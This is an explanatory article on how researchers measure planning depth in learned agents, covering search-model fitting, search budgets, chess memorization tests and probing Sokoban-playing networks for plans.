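# Measuring how far ahead learned agents plan when the rules are hidden or change

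## What is planning depth, and what can be hidden from an agent?

Planning depth is the number of steps ahead an agent considers when it chooses an action. A chess program that examines its own move, the opponent's reply and its own next move looks three steps ahead. Planning depth is harder to measure in a learned agent, which acquires its way of choosing actions through training. Such an agent may work out distant consequences when it chooses a move, or it may choose the same move out of a habit that training gave it for similar positions. Measurement is harder still when the agent hasn't been told the rules, sees only part of the situation, or faces rules that change while it plays.

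### A key, a door and a goal

In a simple example, an agent starts in cell 3 of a corridor of seven cells, numbered from left to right. A key lies in cell 1, a locked door fills cell 5, and the goal is cell 7. A side cell directly above the start holds a coin. The agent has six actions: move left, right, up or down, pick up the key, and open the door. It can pick up the key only in the key's cell, and it can open the door only from cell 4 while holding the key. An action that has no effect still uses a turn. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, stepping onto the coin earns 0.1 points, and the game ends after ten actions.

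Researchers test agents on larger games similar to this one. In the DoorKey task of MiniGrid, a widely used set of grid worlds, a wall with a locked door separates two rooms, and the key is in the room where the agent starts. An agent that explores at random rarely gets through the door. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that the pick-up action has an effect in very few states, and the action that opens the door has an effect in only one.

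A state is everything about the present that affects what happens next. In the corridor, the state consists of the agent's cell, whether it holds the key, whether the door is open, whether the coin is still there, and how many actions remain. The transition rules determine the next state from the current state and the action. The reward is the number of points the agent receives after an action. A policy maps each state to an action or to probabilities of actions. A learned model is a trained approximation of the transition rules, and usually of the rewards too. An agent can use it to simulate actions before taking one.

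Rewards that come later usually count for less. The return from time $t$ is $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The value function gives the return an agent can expect from each state if it follows a given policy. In an example from Kevin Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), $\gamma$ is 0.99, so a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 from 15 steps away and 0.84 from 17. If $\gamma$ is 0, the agent is myopic and considers only the immediate result of each action. Setting $\gamma$ to $1 - 1/T$ amounts to assuming a lifetime of about $T$ steps, so 0.95 corresponds to 20. The discount factor limits how much a distant reward can matter, but it doesn't specify how the agent chooses its actions. An agent can learn in training to act in ways that lead to a reward a hundred steps later, even if it doesn't look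 ahead at all when it acts.

A Markov decision process puts these pieces together. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action and on nothing earlier:

$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad r_t = R(s_t, a_t).$$

In a partially observable Markov decision process the agent receives an observation $o_t$ in place of the state, and has to keep a belief, its probabilities over the states it cannot see:

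$$b_t(s) = p(s_t = s \mid o_{1:t},\, a_{1:t-1}).$$

If the agent could see only its own cell in the corridor, it would have to remember whether it had already opened the door. An exact belief contains all the information the agent needs to choose optimally, but computing one soon becomes infeasible as problems grow.

Reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour by trial and error to raise the return, often produces a neural network that maps each observation straight to an action, with no explicit search. Other learned agents, such as DeepMind's MuZero, learn a model of their environment and search through it before each move. A language model can also act by writing out a move or calling a tool, but it needs a harness, the software that supplies its observations, memory and tools and carries out its actions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of more than 1,500 papers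 on language-model agents, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, unless the evaluator holds the harness fixed.

### Depth and length

The corridor has exactly one solution: left, left, pick up, right three times, open, right three times. This takes ten actions, and the agent can't reach the goal if it wastes even one. Suppose the agent adds up the discounted rewards within its lookahead, with $\gamma$ at 0.99, and treats everything beyond as worth zero. If it looks nine steps ahead or fewer, the coin is the only reward it can find, so it goes up at once to collect it and can no longer reach the goal. If it looks ten steps ahead, it finds the one sequence that reaches the goal, which is worth about 0.91 after discounting, and goes left.

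In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "myopic trap" for an action that scores best locally but leads to a poor outcome. They had a language model answer questions by following links through a graph of facts. The model could see the links and their scores, so ignorance of the rules could not explain a failure. It fell into a trap at the first decision far more often when it chose the best-scoring link at each step than when it used a method with lookahead. When the experimenters forced a correct first step, the methods performed equally well, and when they forced the trap, all of them failed. Wang and colleagues also prove that for any episode length of two or more steps, there is an environment in which choosing by local scores yields zero reward while the best plan yields an arbitrarily large one.

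That proof concerns the worst case, and long tasks need not resemble it. Suppose the corridor's door is always open, the key and the side coin are gone, and the goal is 1,000 cells right of the start. The agent is allowed 1,000 actions, and every cell on the way holds a coin. If it compares only the immediate rewards of its six actions, it will step right each time, collect a coin, and reach the goal on its last action. One step of lookahead is enough for this task, even though it is a hundred times as long as the puzzle.

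Episode length, the number of actions in a run, therefore doesn't indicate planning depth. Chen and colleagues' survey uses "horizon" for a similar measure of length, the number of sequential decisions a task requires. The "time horizon" in many reports on AI progress also measures length. It is the time a person would need for tasks that an agent completes at a given success rate, such as half. An agent can fail a long task without failing to look ahead, because it can also forget, drift from its goal or make one mistake too many.

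Required depth is the smallest lookahead with which a task can be solved, given a stated way of evaluating the positions where lookahead stops. Changing the evaluation can change the required depth. The ten-step puzzle has a required depth of ten if those positions count as zero. With a perfect value function, one step is enough, because the value of the state to the left already includes the goal. If the agent instead rates each position by the average outcome of random play from there, the required depth is nine. After nine correct actions, a random tenth action reaches the goal one time in six, which is worth more than the coin. After eight, the chance is only one in 36, which is too low to beat the coin.

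The choice of evaluation also matters a great deal in benchmark games. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, computed complete tables of states and transitions for 155 deterministic environments, including shortened Atari games and MiniGrid levels. In about two-thirds of them, an agent plays optimally if it always picks the action after which purely random play scores best on average. One step of lookahead is therefore enough, although episodes run for 10 to 200 steps. They also compare an environment that rewards every correct action with a variant that gives the total reward at the end. Under a measure that ignores everything beyond the planning window, the first requires one step of planning and the second requires planning over the full episode. With random play as the evaluation, both are equally difficult,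 because random continuations reach the end of the episode, where the delayed reward is given.

Their own measure, the effective horizon, combines lookahead depth with the amount of sampling needed to tell the actions apart: $H = k + \log_A m$, where $k$ is the number of lookahead steps, $m$ the number of random continuations and $A$ the number of available actions. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, they obtain a bound of 10.2, but $k$ is only 1. The remaining 9.2 corresponds to at most about 25,000 continuations for each of three actions. The corridor without its coin is the extreme case, because random play reaches the goal about once in ten million attempts after a first step left and never after any other first action. One step of lookahead therefore identifies the right action in principle, but an agent would need millions of trials to detect the difference.

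Required depth is a property of the task, while search depth and decision depth are properties of the agent. Search depth is how many steps ahead the agent considers, whether or not this affects its choice. Decision depth is how many steps ahead a consequence can be and still change the choice. An agent could write out all ten actions of the corridor's solution and then step up to the coin, which would give it a search depth of ten and a decision depth of one. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found something similar in language models playing four-in-a-row. They fitted search models to the moves and found that positions deeper than the language models' own next move did little to explain their choices, even where the written reasoning explored those positions.

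The opposite mismatch is also possible. An agent that has practised the corridor thousands of times may turn left at once, with a search depth of zero, because the goal shaped that habit during training. An observer who sees only the moves cannot distinguish this agent from one that searched all ten steps.

### What the agent cannot see, and what may change

An evaluator can withhold the transition rules, the reward, or part of the current state. In the corridor, the agent may not know that the door needs the key or that cell 7 is the goal. Even if it knows both, it may not know whether the door is already open. A hidden rule is a transition rule or win condition that the evaluator knows but does not tell the agent.

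The three can be treated mathematically as one. *Reinforcement Learning* treats unknown rules as a hidden variable that stays fixed, which turns a problem with hidden rules into a special kind of partially observable process. If the corridor contains a yellow and a blue key, the agent may begin with a belief of one half that yellow opens the door, and a single attempt shows whether it does. The distinction still matters for measurement because an agent can be good at finding rules and poor at tracking hidden positions, or the reverse. Once the agent has found a rule, it can use it for as long as the rule holds, whereas it may need to track a hidden position at every step.

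When an environment changes, the change itself may also be hidden from the agent. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for changing environments, sorts earlier work by what changes, how it changes, whether the agent can detect the change and whether it knows the new value. Its example is Frozen Lake, a grid of slippery ice on which the agent moves in its intended direction only with some probability. When the ice becomes more slippery, the agent may be told only that something has changed, told the size of the change as well, or told nothing (a silent change). The change may happen once, several times within an episode, or between episodes. It may also be abrupt or gradual. In an example of gradual change, the pole that a cart must balance gets heavier by a fixed amount at every step.

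*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) also uses a key and a door. An agent learns that the yellow key opens the door, but at a set point in training the yellow key stops working and the blue one opens it instead. The agent isn't told about the switch and discovers it only when the yellow key fails. *NovGrid* classifies changes by whether the best solution becomes longer (a second key is now necessary), becomes shorter (the door no longer locks) or stays the same length, as when the keys are swapped. Changes that leave the length the same help separate the causes of failure, because an agent that starts to fail after one can't be failing because the solution has become too long for its lookahead. When the best solution becomes shorter, an agent that has stopped exploring may keep fetching a key for an unlocked door and never register a failure. In NovGrid the switch takes effect at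 the start of an episode. NS-Gym permits a switch during an episode, when the agent can already be holding the wrong key, halfway through a plan that was correct when it began.

| Game | Transition rules | Reward or goal | Current state | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Known | Known | Visible | None |
| Card game with face-down cards | Known | Known | Partly hidden | None |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Not told | Not told | Shown as a picture each turn | Later levels combine earlier mechanics |
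| Corridor with a mid-run key swap | Told, then no longer true | Known | Visible | Once, abrupt, silent |

Chess is at the simple end because the board shows the whole state, apart from details such as castling rights, which the record of moves supplies. The game without instructions in the table comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of machine reasoning. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of small turn-based games in which the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most a handful of keys, an undo and a click. Nobody tells the agent what the controls do or what counts as winning. It has to explore, form a model of the game, guess the goal and then plan, and failing at any of these steps can lead to a poor score.

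An evaluator may know the rules even when the agent does not. The foundation's studio wrote the ARC-AGI-3 games, checked that a million steps of random play would not beat any level beyond the introductory one, and tested the games on people. In NS-Gym, the experimenter sets the changing quantities outside the agent's decision-making. An evaluator who knows the rules can work out the shortest solution if the game is small enough, compare the agent with a program that has full knowledge of the rules, or give the agent the rules and see what improves. These options are unavailable in a field trial with a robot or a live market, where the evaluator does not know the rules either.

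The evaluator may also withhold a rule that the agent has already learned in training. The foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on the older ARC puzzles, which present coloured grids as arrays of digits. In its reasoning, the model matched the digits to the correct colours, although the prompt did not give the mapping. The foundation concluded that the puzzles were well represented in the model's training data.

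## How is planning depth measured when the rules are known?

In chess and similar board games, the agent and the evaluator both know the rules and see the whole position, so a hidden rule can't explain a bad move. These games are therefore the baseline for measuring planning depth. Researchers can fit search models to an agent's moves, vary how much search the agent does, or set tasks whose required depth they know. An agent that judges positions well may play like one that searches deeply, which complicates all three methods.

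### Fitting search models to moves

A fitted search model is a program that chooses moves by looking ahead and has a few adjustable parameters. Researchers set the parameters so that the program gives the highest possible probability to the moves a player actually made, and then treat the program's depth as an estimate of the player's. The program needs a heuristic function, which scores a position from visible features such as open lines of two or three pieces. It also needs a backup rule, which carries the scores of later positions back to the moves available now. The usual rule is minimax, in which the program takes the highest value on its own turns and assumes that the opponent will choose the lowest. A softmax function then turns the values into probabilities, since players don't always choose the move that looks best to them:

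$$P(a) = \frac{e^{V(a)}}{\sum_b e^{V(b)}}.$$

Suppose a player can choose move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The table gives heuristic scores from the player's point of view.

| Move | Score right after the move | Scores after the two replies | Myopic value | Full-tree value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −4 and 2 | 3 | −4 |
| B | 1 | 0 and 2 | 1 | 0 |

A myopic player compares 3 with 1 and chooses A with a probability of 0.88. A player who uses the full tree expects the opponent's best reply, which leaves −4 after A and 0 after B, and chooses A with a probability of 0.02. If the player chose A, the choice is evidence for the myopic model. Researchers add up the logarithms of the probabilities each model gives to the player's actual moves, over many moves, to see which model fits better.

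The fitted depth depends on the heuristic, just as required depth depends on how positions are evaluated. Suppose the −4 comes from a threat that was already on the board before the opponent replied. A heuristic that included this threat would give A a low score without any lookahead, and the myopic player would choose B too.

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* to study people playing four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty cell of a four-by-nine board, and the first to line up four wins. The game allows deeper planning than most laboratory tasks but is simple enough, unlike chess, for precise estimates of depth. Their program repeatedly extends the line of play that currently looks most promising, and a stopping parameter controls how long it continues. *People use fast and flat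 simulation to reason about new games*, a later study that adapts the program, gives the average as 636 extensions, or a depth of about five.

The search involves chance, so no simple formula gives the probability of a move. The researchers use inverse binomial sampling instead, according to *Human planning in large state spaces*, an Oxford Talks abstract for a lecture on this work. They run the program repeatedly on a position until it produces the player's move, then estimate the probability from the number of attempts.

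The estimated depths were between four and six plies (a ply is one move by one player) and increased with expertise. The search model also predicted people's moves better than a myopic model did. Different algorithms can produce the same moves, so evidence other than moves is valuable. In an earlier version of the study, van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues (2021) also tested the model against response times and eye movements. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* checks the fit itself by using neural networks trained on a large set of human moves to estimate how accurate any model's predictions could be.

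### Search trees in written reasoning

Language models often write out the moves they consider, whereas a person's search tree is hidden. In the four-in-a-row study mentioned earlier, Chen and colleagues extracted search trees from this written reasoning. They entered 27 language models in a tournament where every pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. The prompt stated the rules and gave the current board. Thirteen of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, return only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers the other 14, which produced 9,696 complete traces.

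GPT-5 then converted each trace into a tree, with the player's candidate moves at depth 1, the opponent's replies at depth 2, and so on. It was instructed to include only moves named in the trace. If a trace contains two first moves and two replies to one of them, the tree has two branches, and one of these splits again. A human annotator did the same for 140 traces. The two versions agreed on the maximum depth in 98.6% of these traces and on the entire tree in 75%. Most of the disagreements were small.

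The trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.78 ply across models. Individual models' averages ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 ply. Models with larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B built larger trees and won more games when the experimenters raised its reasoning effort.

Chen and colleagues predicted each model's win rate from its depth and breadth (the number of first moves it considers) to find out which accounted for the wins. Breadth had a clear positive effect (a coefficient of 0.075, p = 0.0025), but they detected no effect of depth (−0.015, p = 0.82). The analysis could easily have missed a modest effect of depth, because there were so few models and depth and breadth tended to rise together.

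To separate search depth from decision depth, Chen and colleagues fitted several search models to the extracted trees. All used the same heuristic, which counts open lines of two, three and four pieces and rewards closeness to the centre. They differed in how they backed up values. For a position $s$ with successors $s'$ in the tree, the general rule is

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \cdot \begin{cases} \max_{s'} V(s') & \text{if the player is to move} \\ \min_{s'} V(s') & \text{if the opponent is to move,} \end{cases}$$

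and at the end of a line $V(s)$ is simply the heuristic score $h(s)$. Here $\gamma$ is the weight of deeper positions, and it has nothing to do with the discounting of later rewards. The full-tree model sets it to 1, the myopic model sets it to 0, and the discount model estimates it from the moves. A no-tree model ignores the written reasoning and scores every legal move with the heuristic. In the example above, A is worth $3 - 7\gamma$ and B is worth $1 - \gamma$, so the preference switches from A to B when $\gamma$ passes one third.

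The myopic model predicted moves better than the full-tree model for each of 13 language models. A fourteenth had too few usable trees. In turns where only one of the two models predicted the move correctly, it was the myopic model 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times. The estimated $\gamma$ was close to zero throughout. The no-tree model did worse than the myopic one, so the written reasoning carried information about the choice, mainly by showing which moves the language model was considering.

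The heuristic came from research on people, and a poor heuristic could make deep search look useless. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with 15 general features that counted every mixture of pieces on each possible winning line. The myopic model still fitted better than the full-tree model for all 13 language models. The estimated $\gamma$ was zero for ten of them and 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the other three. The highest value, for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, is large enough to change the choice from A to B in the example, so the evidence for myopia is stronger for some models than for others.

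They also tested whether the fitting procedure could tell the two kinds of player apart. They generated artificial moves from each fitted model, and the procedure identified the right model for 12 of the 13 language models. However, the artificial players used the same heuristic features as the models fitted to them, so the check doesn't show what would happen if a language model searched the full tree but judged positions by quite different features.

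Fitted models show only that the reasoning and the moves are correlated. To test cause and effect, Chen and colleagues cut passages from the reasoning of three language models and had each model immediately choose a move again using the remaining text. Claude Opus 4.7 had labelled each paragraph with the candidate move it discussed and the depth of any moves it mentioned. The experimenters always cut the closing statement of the decision, since a model could otherwise repeat it. Cutting only this statement changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. The table shows how often the move changed after further cuts for each language model.

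| Cut in addition to the closing statement | Branch of the chosen move | Largest branch of another move |
|---|---|---|
| The whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| All but paragraphs that mention only the player's first move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, but paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies also stay | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

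The reasoning about the chosen move clearly mattered, but the models nearly always returned to their original choice when the deeper lines were removed. The experiment can't detect all of the deeper lines' influence, however. A paragraph that ends a branch by calling the candidate move strong may mention no other move, in which case it counts as depth 1 and stays in the reasoning. If the model reached that verdict through the deeper lines, they still influence the choice after they are removed. The results from the fitted models make this less likely, because if the verdicts had followed from minimax over the deeper lines, the full-tree model should have fit better.

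The study covers one game, and none of the 14 models is at the current frontier. Its comparison with people is indirect because the human figure of four to six plies comes from trees that researchers inferred from moves, while the figure of 1.78 comes from moves that language models wrote down. A language model may also evaluate replies without writing them down, and detecting this would take evidence from inside the network. Looking only a short way ahead can be sensible if predictions of distant positions are unreliable.

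### Varying the search budget

An evaluator who controls how much an agent searches can measure the effect of search by experiment. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports such an experiment with MuZero, an agent that plans by running simulations. Each simulation follows one line of play through MuZero's learned model, adds a new position and updates the estimates along the way. One network was trained for Go with 800 simulations per move and another for the Atari game Ms. Pacman with 50, and each was then tested with other numbers of simulations. Longer searches improved play much more in Go than in Ms. Pacman.

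A higher score with more simulations shows that search helps, but not whether the agent needs search to choose its moves or only needed it while learning. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these roles in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including 9×9 Go, two Atari games and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Some versions used search to compute what the network should learn, some used it to choose actions during training, and some used it for both. The paper reports median results on a scale where an untrained network scores 0 and the full system scores 100.

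| Use of search | Median score |
|---|---|
| One step of lookahead for learning, none for acting | 46.7 |
| Full search to choose actions in training only | 66.7 |
| Full search to compute learning targets only | 68.5 |
| Both of these, but no search in the final test | 90.3 |
| Search in training and in the final test | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search therefore came during training, and the network retained it when the experimenters turned search off. Only 9×9 Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, benefited strongly from search in the final test. Sokoban gained little, although people generally think of it as a planning puzzle. The network still learned to play Sokoban and Go reasonably well even when search during training was limited to two steps.

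An agent may take distant consequences into account even if extra search doesn't improve its play, because its network may already prefer the moves that a search would find. Extra search can also make play worse. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the number of simulations to 625, the median score fell 4.7 points below the baseline. They suspected errors in the learned model, which accumulate over long simulations. When they replaced the learned model with the real game, extra simulations raised the score by a median of only about 2 points.

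Search also relies on the value function, which scores the positions where the search stops. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's selective search with one that examined every action in turn, and performance collapsed even with a perfect simulator. This was probably because the value function was inaccurate after actions the agent rarely took, and the new search evaluated all of them. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports the same weakness in AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, whose value estimates were worst in positions it had rarely or never seen in training. The paper also reports that AlphaZero and a modified version both played optimally with search, but the modified version was much stronger without it, a difference that an evaluator would miss by testing only with search.

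Later work made the search budget easier to vary. *AlphaZero-Inspired Game Learning* (2022) describes agents that train without search and add it only when they play. With 1,000 search iterations per move, its Connect Four agent won all ten games it played as second player against another program, although the first player can force a win. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model trained to write out a search tree of the size stated in its prompt, from one to three levels deep with two to five moves at each branching. The model's playing strength rose smoothly with the search budget. An evaluator can therefore set the search depth directly, but only in a model that has learned to search in this format.

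With general language models, evaluators can usually change only the reasoning effort, which is a much coarser setting. GPT-OSS-120B won more games at high effort, but it also wrote more and built larger trees, so evaluators can't attribute the improvement to depth alone.

### Grading tasks by required depth

An evaluator can also change the task instead of the agent. The evaluator runs planners that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, and records the smallest depth that solves each problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* does this with puzzles in which people collect gems. It sorts the problems into eight groups that require depths from 1 to 8, and compares people's first plans with those of planners at each depth. In every group, people's behaviour best matched the planner with exactly the required depth. People who looked one step ahead in the easiest problems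 could evidently look further. A test of easy problems can therefore underestimate how deeply an agent can plan.

The effective horizon of Laidlaw and colleagues grades tasks by how hard they are to learn through random exploration. It rests on a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP. At each time step, GORP tries every sequence of $k$ actions, follows each with $m$ random continuations to the end of the episode, and averages the returns. It keeps the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next time step. With $A$ actions and episodes of $T$ steps, the amount of experience it needs is

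$$T^2 A^k m = T^2 A^{k + \log_A m}.$$

The effective horizon is the smallest exponent of $A$ with which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. In the corridor with the coin, this takes $k = 9$ and $m = 4$, because at least one of four random tenth actions reaches the goal with probability 0.52, and one success in four is worth more than the coin. The effective horizon is therefore $9 + \log_6 4$, or about 9.8, just under the episode's ten steps. GORP would need about four billion steps of experience.

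To test this measure against actual training, Laidlaw and colleagues ran two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, for up to five million steps on each of their benchmark environments. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of the 104 environments where it is enough to look one step ahead and evaluate each action by random play from there, but in only 15 of the other 51. Among the environments PPO solved, the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with training time, compared with 0.24 for a worst-case bound that uses only episode length and the number of actions.

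Strong results on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of deep planning. But the effective horizon has limits as a grading method. Calculating it requires a complete table of states and transitions, and Laidlaw and colleagues developed it for deterministic environments. It also doesn't account for how well an agent can apply what it learned in one state to similar states.

In two-player games, researchers can also estimate an agent's planning depth by playing it against opponents that search to a fixed depth. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a Connect Four network whose builder set its weights directly instead of training them. The network applies a heuristic and does no search. It won more than 99% of games against an opponent that moved at random, but lost all 800 games to a program that looked four plies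 ahead. An agent can therefore beat weak opponents almost every time without looking ahead. The search program also had its own heuristic, so its wins reflect the quality of that heuristic as well as its search depth.

### Strong play without search

Training can produce a value function accurate enough to make deep lookahead unnecessary. In chess, a forced mate in three moves spans five plies, three by the attacker and two by the defender. An agent that scored every position short of mate as zero would have to look all five plies ahead to find the mate, but an agent with an accurate value function could choose the right first move with a shallower search.

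In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained small language models to choose chess moves directly from positions, without written reasoning or a search program. The best model has 25 million parameters and learned from 13.4 million positions labelled with the best move, nearly all from a puzzle database. It solved 74.5% of 300 puzzles that required mate in one, two or three moves, where a solution counted only if every move was correct. ChessGPT, which has 3 billion parameters and was trained on chess games and writing about chess, solved 16.1%. Tang had removed the test positions from the puzzle training data, so the small model solved them using patterns it had learned from similar puzzles.

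A third version, trained only on games that a chess engine played against weaker versions of itself, solved 2.1% of the puzzles and often proposed illegal moves. Tang takes these results as evidence of pattern matching, and the contrast suggests that the skill depends on the kind of positions in training. But this version was trained on fewer than 55,000 positions and received a twentieth of the training, which may explain much of the gap.

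To separate familiarity from skill in large language models, evaluators need positions that the models are unlikely to have seen, although the training data are secret. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, constructed three sets of 500 positions:

- **Familiar:** positions that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games.
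- **Near-familiar:** positions after 20 random plies from the normal start that don't appear in the database.
- **Unfamiliar:** legal positions with both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

The chess engine Stockfish measured how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn (centipawns). An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, the maximum. All the language models played worst in the unfamiliar positions. At its lowest thinking setting, Gemini 3 Flash lost an average of 14 centipawns per move in familiar positions and 729 in unfamiliar ones, and its share of illegal moves rose from 0.2% to 51.6%. For Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, the share of illegal moves rose from 2.2% to 72.0%.

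The illegal moves are the clearest sign of reliance on familiar patterns, because the rules are the same in every position. They don't measure planning depth, though, since an agent can fail to apply the rules before it starts looking ahead. When only legal moves were counted, the GPT models with little or no reasoning did no better than random play in unfamiliar positions. This comparison is uncertain too, because random positions may be harder as well as less familiar. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that combines a neural network with search, lost between 4 and 54 points per move, depending on the set of positions. Pleiss and colleagues also had no human results for comparison.

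As another budget test, they raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to moderate. If the model played well in familiar positions from memory but could plan when necessary, extra reasoning should help most where memory is least useful. The average loss fell by 77% in familiar positions, 85% in near-familiar ones and 65% in unfamiliar ones. With moderate effort, GPT-5 still lost 299 points per move in unfamiliar positions, compared with 12 in familiar ones.

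Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly amplifies what the model has memorised, citing a relative improvement of 22.5% per 1,000 tokens of reasoning in familiar positions but only 3.8% in unfamiliar ones. Those figures are the total improvement divided by the number of tokens, and GPT-5 used about five times as many tokens in the unfamiliar positions. Since no improvement can exceed 100%, long reasoning will always look inefficient on this measure. The large gain in near-familiar positions also suggests that reasoning does more than retrieve known moves.

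A fairer test would separate knowledge of the rules from planning. Pleiss and colleagues suggest giving the models a list of legal moves to choose from, and using rare positions that match the familiar ones in material and number of legal moves. If those positions also contained forced mates of known length, the evaluator could vary how far ahead the agent must plan independently of how familiar the position is. An agent that plans should then succeed to a similar depth in both kinds of position, whereas one that relies on memory should do much worse in the unfamiliar ones.

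## Can a plan be found inside the network?

When an agent's moves don't show whether it planned, an evaluator with access to its neural network can look inside the network. For every input, the network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, before it produces an action. If the agent has already settled on its next ten moves, the activations should contain some trace of them. Researchers look for this trace with a probe, then change the activations to see whether the trace affects what the agent does.

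### Training a probe

A probe is a simple model that predicts a fact from a network's activations. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on an agent that plays Sokoban. The agent has to push four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. It can't pull, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a search program. Its network has three layers and runs through them three times before each action. Each layer keeps 32 activations for every square of the eight-by-eight grid.

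Bush and colleagues trained and tested their probes in four steps:

1. They ran the agent on 3,000 levels and recorded its activations at every step.
2. After each level, they went back and labelled every square at every step with what happened there later. One set of labels gave the direction in which the agent next pushed a box off the square, or "never" if it didn't. Another gave the direction from which the agent next stepped onto the square.
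3. For each set of labels, they fitted a linear classifier. It gives label $k$ the score $l_k = w_k \cdot g$, where $g$ is the list of activations at the square and $w_k$ is a list of learned weights, and it picks the label with the highest score. Five labels and 32 activations require only 160 weights, so the probe has little capacity to solve the puzzle itself.
4. They tested the probes on 1,000 new levels and compared them with probes that received only the board.

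The comparison in the last step matters because future moves can be predictable without any plan. If an agent has learned the corridor's ten actions by habit, a probe could predict all of them from the starting position. In Sokoban, probes given the network's activations did far better than probes given the board, so the network had computed something about its future moves that a simple model could not get from the board.

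### Changing what the probe reads

The network may still make no use of this information. To find out, Bush and colleagues added the weights for a chosen label to the activations at a square:

$$g' = g + w_k.$$

This raises the score of label $k$ by $\lVert w_k \rVert^2$. Suppose a square has only two activations, $g = (1, 2)$, and the weights are $(2, -1)$ for "right" and $(0, 1)$ for "up". The scores are 0 for "right" and 2 for "up", so the probe predicts "up". Adding $(2, -1)$ changes the activations to $(3, 1)$ and the scores to 5 and 1, so the probe predicts "right". If the agent then pushes the box right, the network uses the information. If it still pushes the box up, the probe may have found something that doesn't influence the agent's choice.

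Bush and colleagues built 400 levels, each with a short and a long route. The agent walked the route in 200 levels and pushed a box along it in the other 200. It normally took the short route. The researchers added the "never" weights on the short route and marked only the first step of the long one. When they made these changes in the last layer, the agent solved 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the pushing levels by the long route. With random changes of similar size, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1%.

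Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, intervened on a network of the same design as it played difficult standard levels. The table compares how well four of their probes predicted the future with how often an intervention changed the agent's action as intended. An F1 score of 100 means a probe found every true case with no false alarms. The best-case column counts an intervention as successful if it worked for at least one of the alternatives.

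| What the probe predicts | Prediction (F1) | Action changed, average | Action changed, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from each square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent next leaves each square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent moves next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it fills next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The network seems to plan in terms of the next box if we judge only by how well that box can be predicted from its activations. But editing the activations to change the predicted box rarely changed the network's action, so good prediction is weak evidence that a network uses a plan. A failed intervention doesn't prove that the network isn't using one, either. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations at only one square, and they suspected that this disrupted the network because other squares still held the old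 plan.

### Fifty steps ahead in Sokoban

The push-direction probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. This figure shows how much of the agent's future behaviour the network stores, but it isn't a decision depth of 50. The interventions changed the agent's immediate behaviour, but nobody showed that a consequence 50 steps away altered the current move.

Taufeeque and colleagues also distinguished a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from a search, which generates several plans and selects the one with the best predicted outcome. They found a plan but little sign of a search. They could not recover a value for each competing plan with any probe. Extra computing time also helped on different levels from those where a standard search program had to examine more positions.

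The plan improved with time. Six extra rounds of computation before the first move raised the agent's success rate by 4.7%. The agent solved some levels only with these extra rounds. Without them, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early in those levels. The agent had also learned to gain time by walking in circles at the start of a level. When the experimenters gave it six rounds in advance, about three-quarters of these early circles disappeared.

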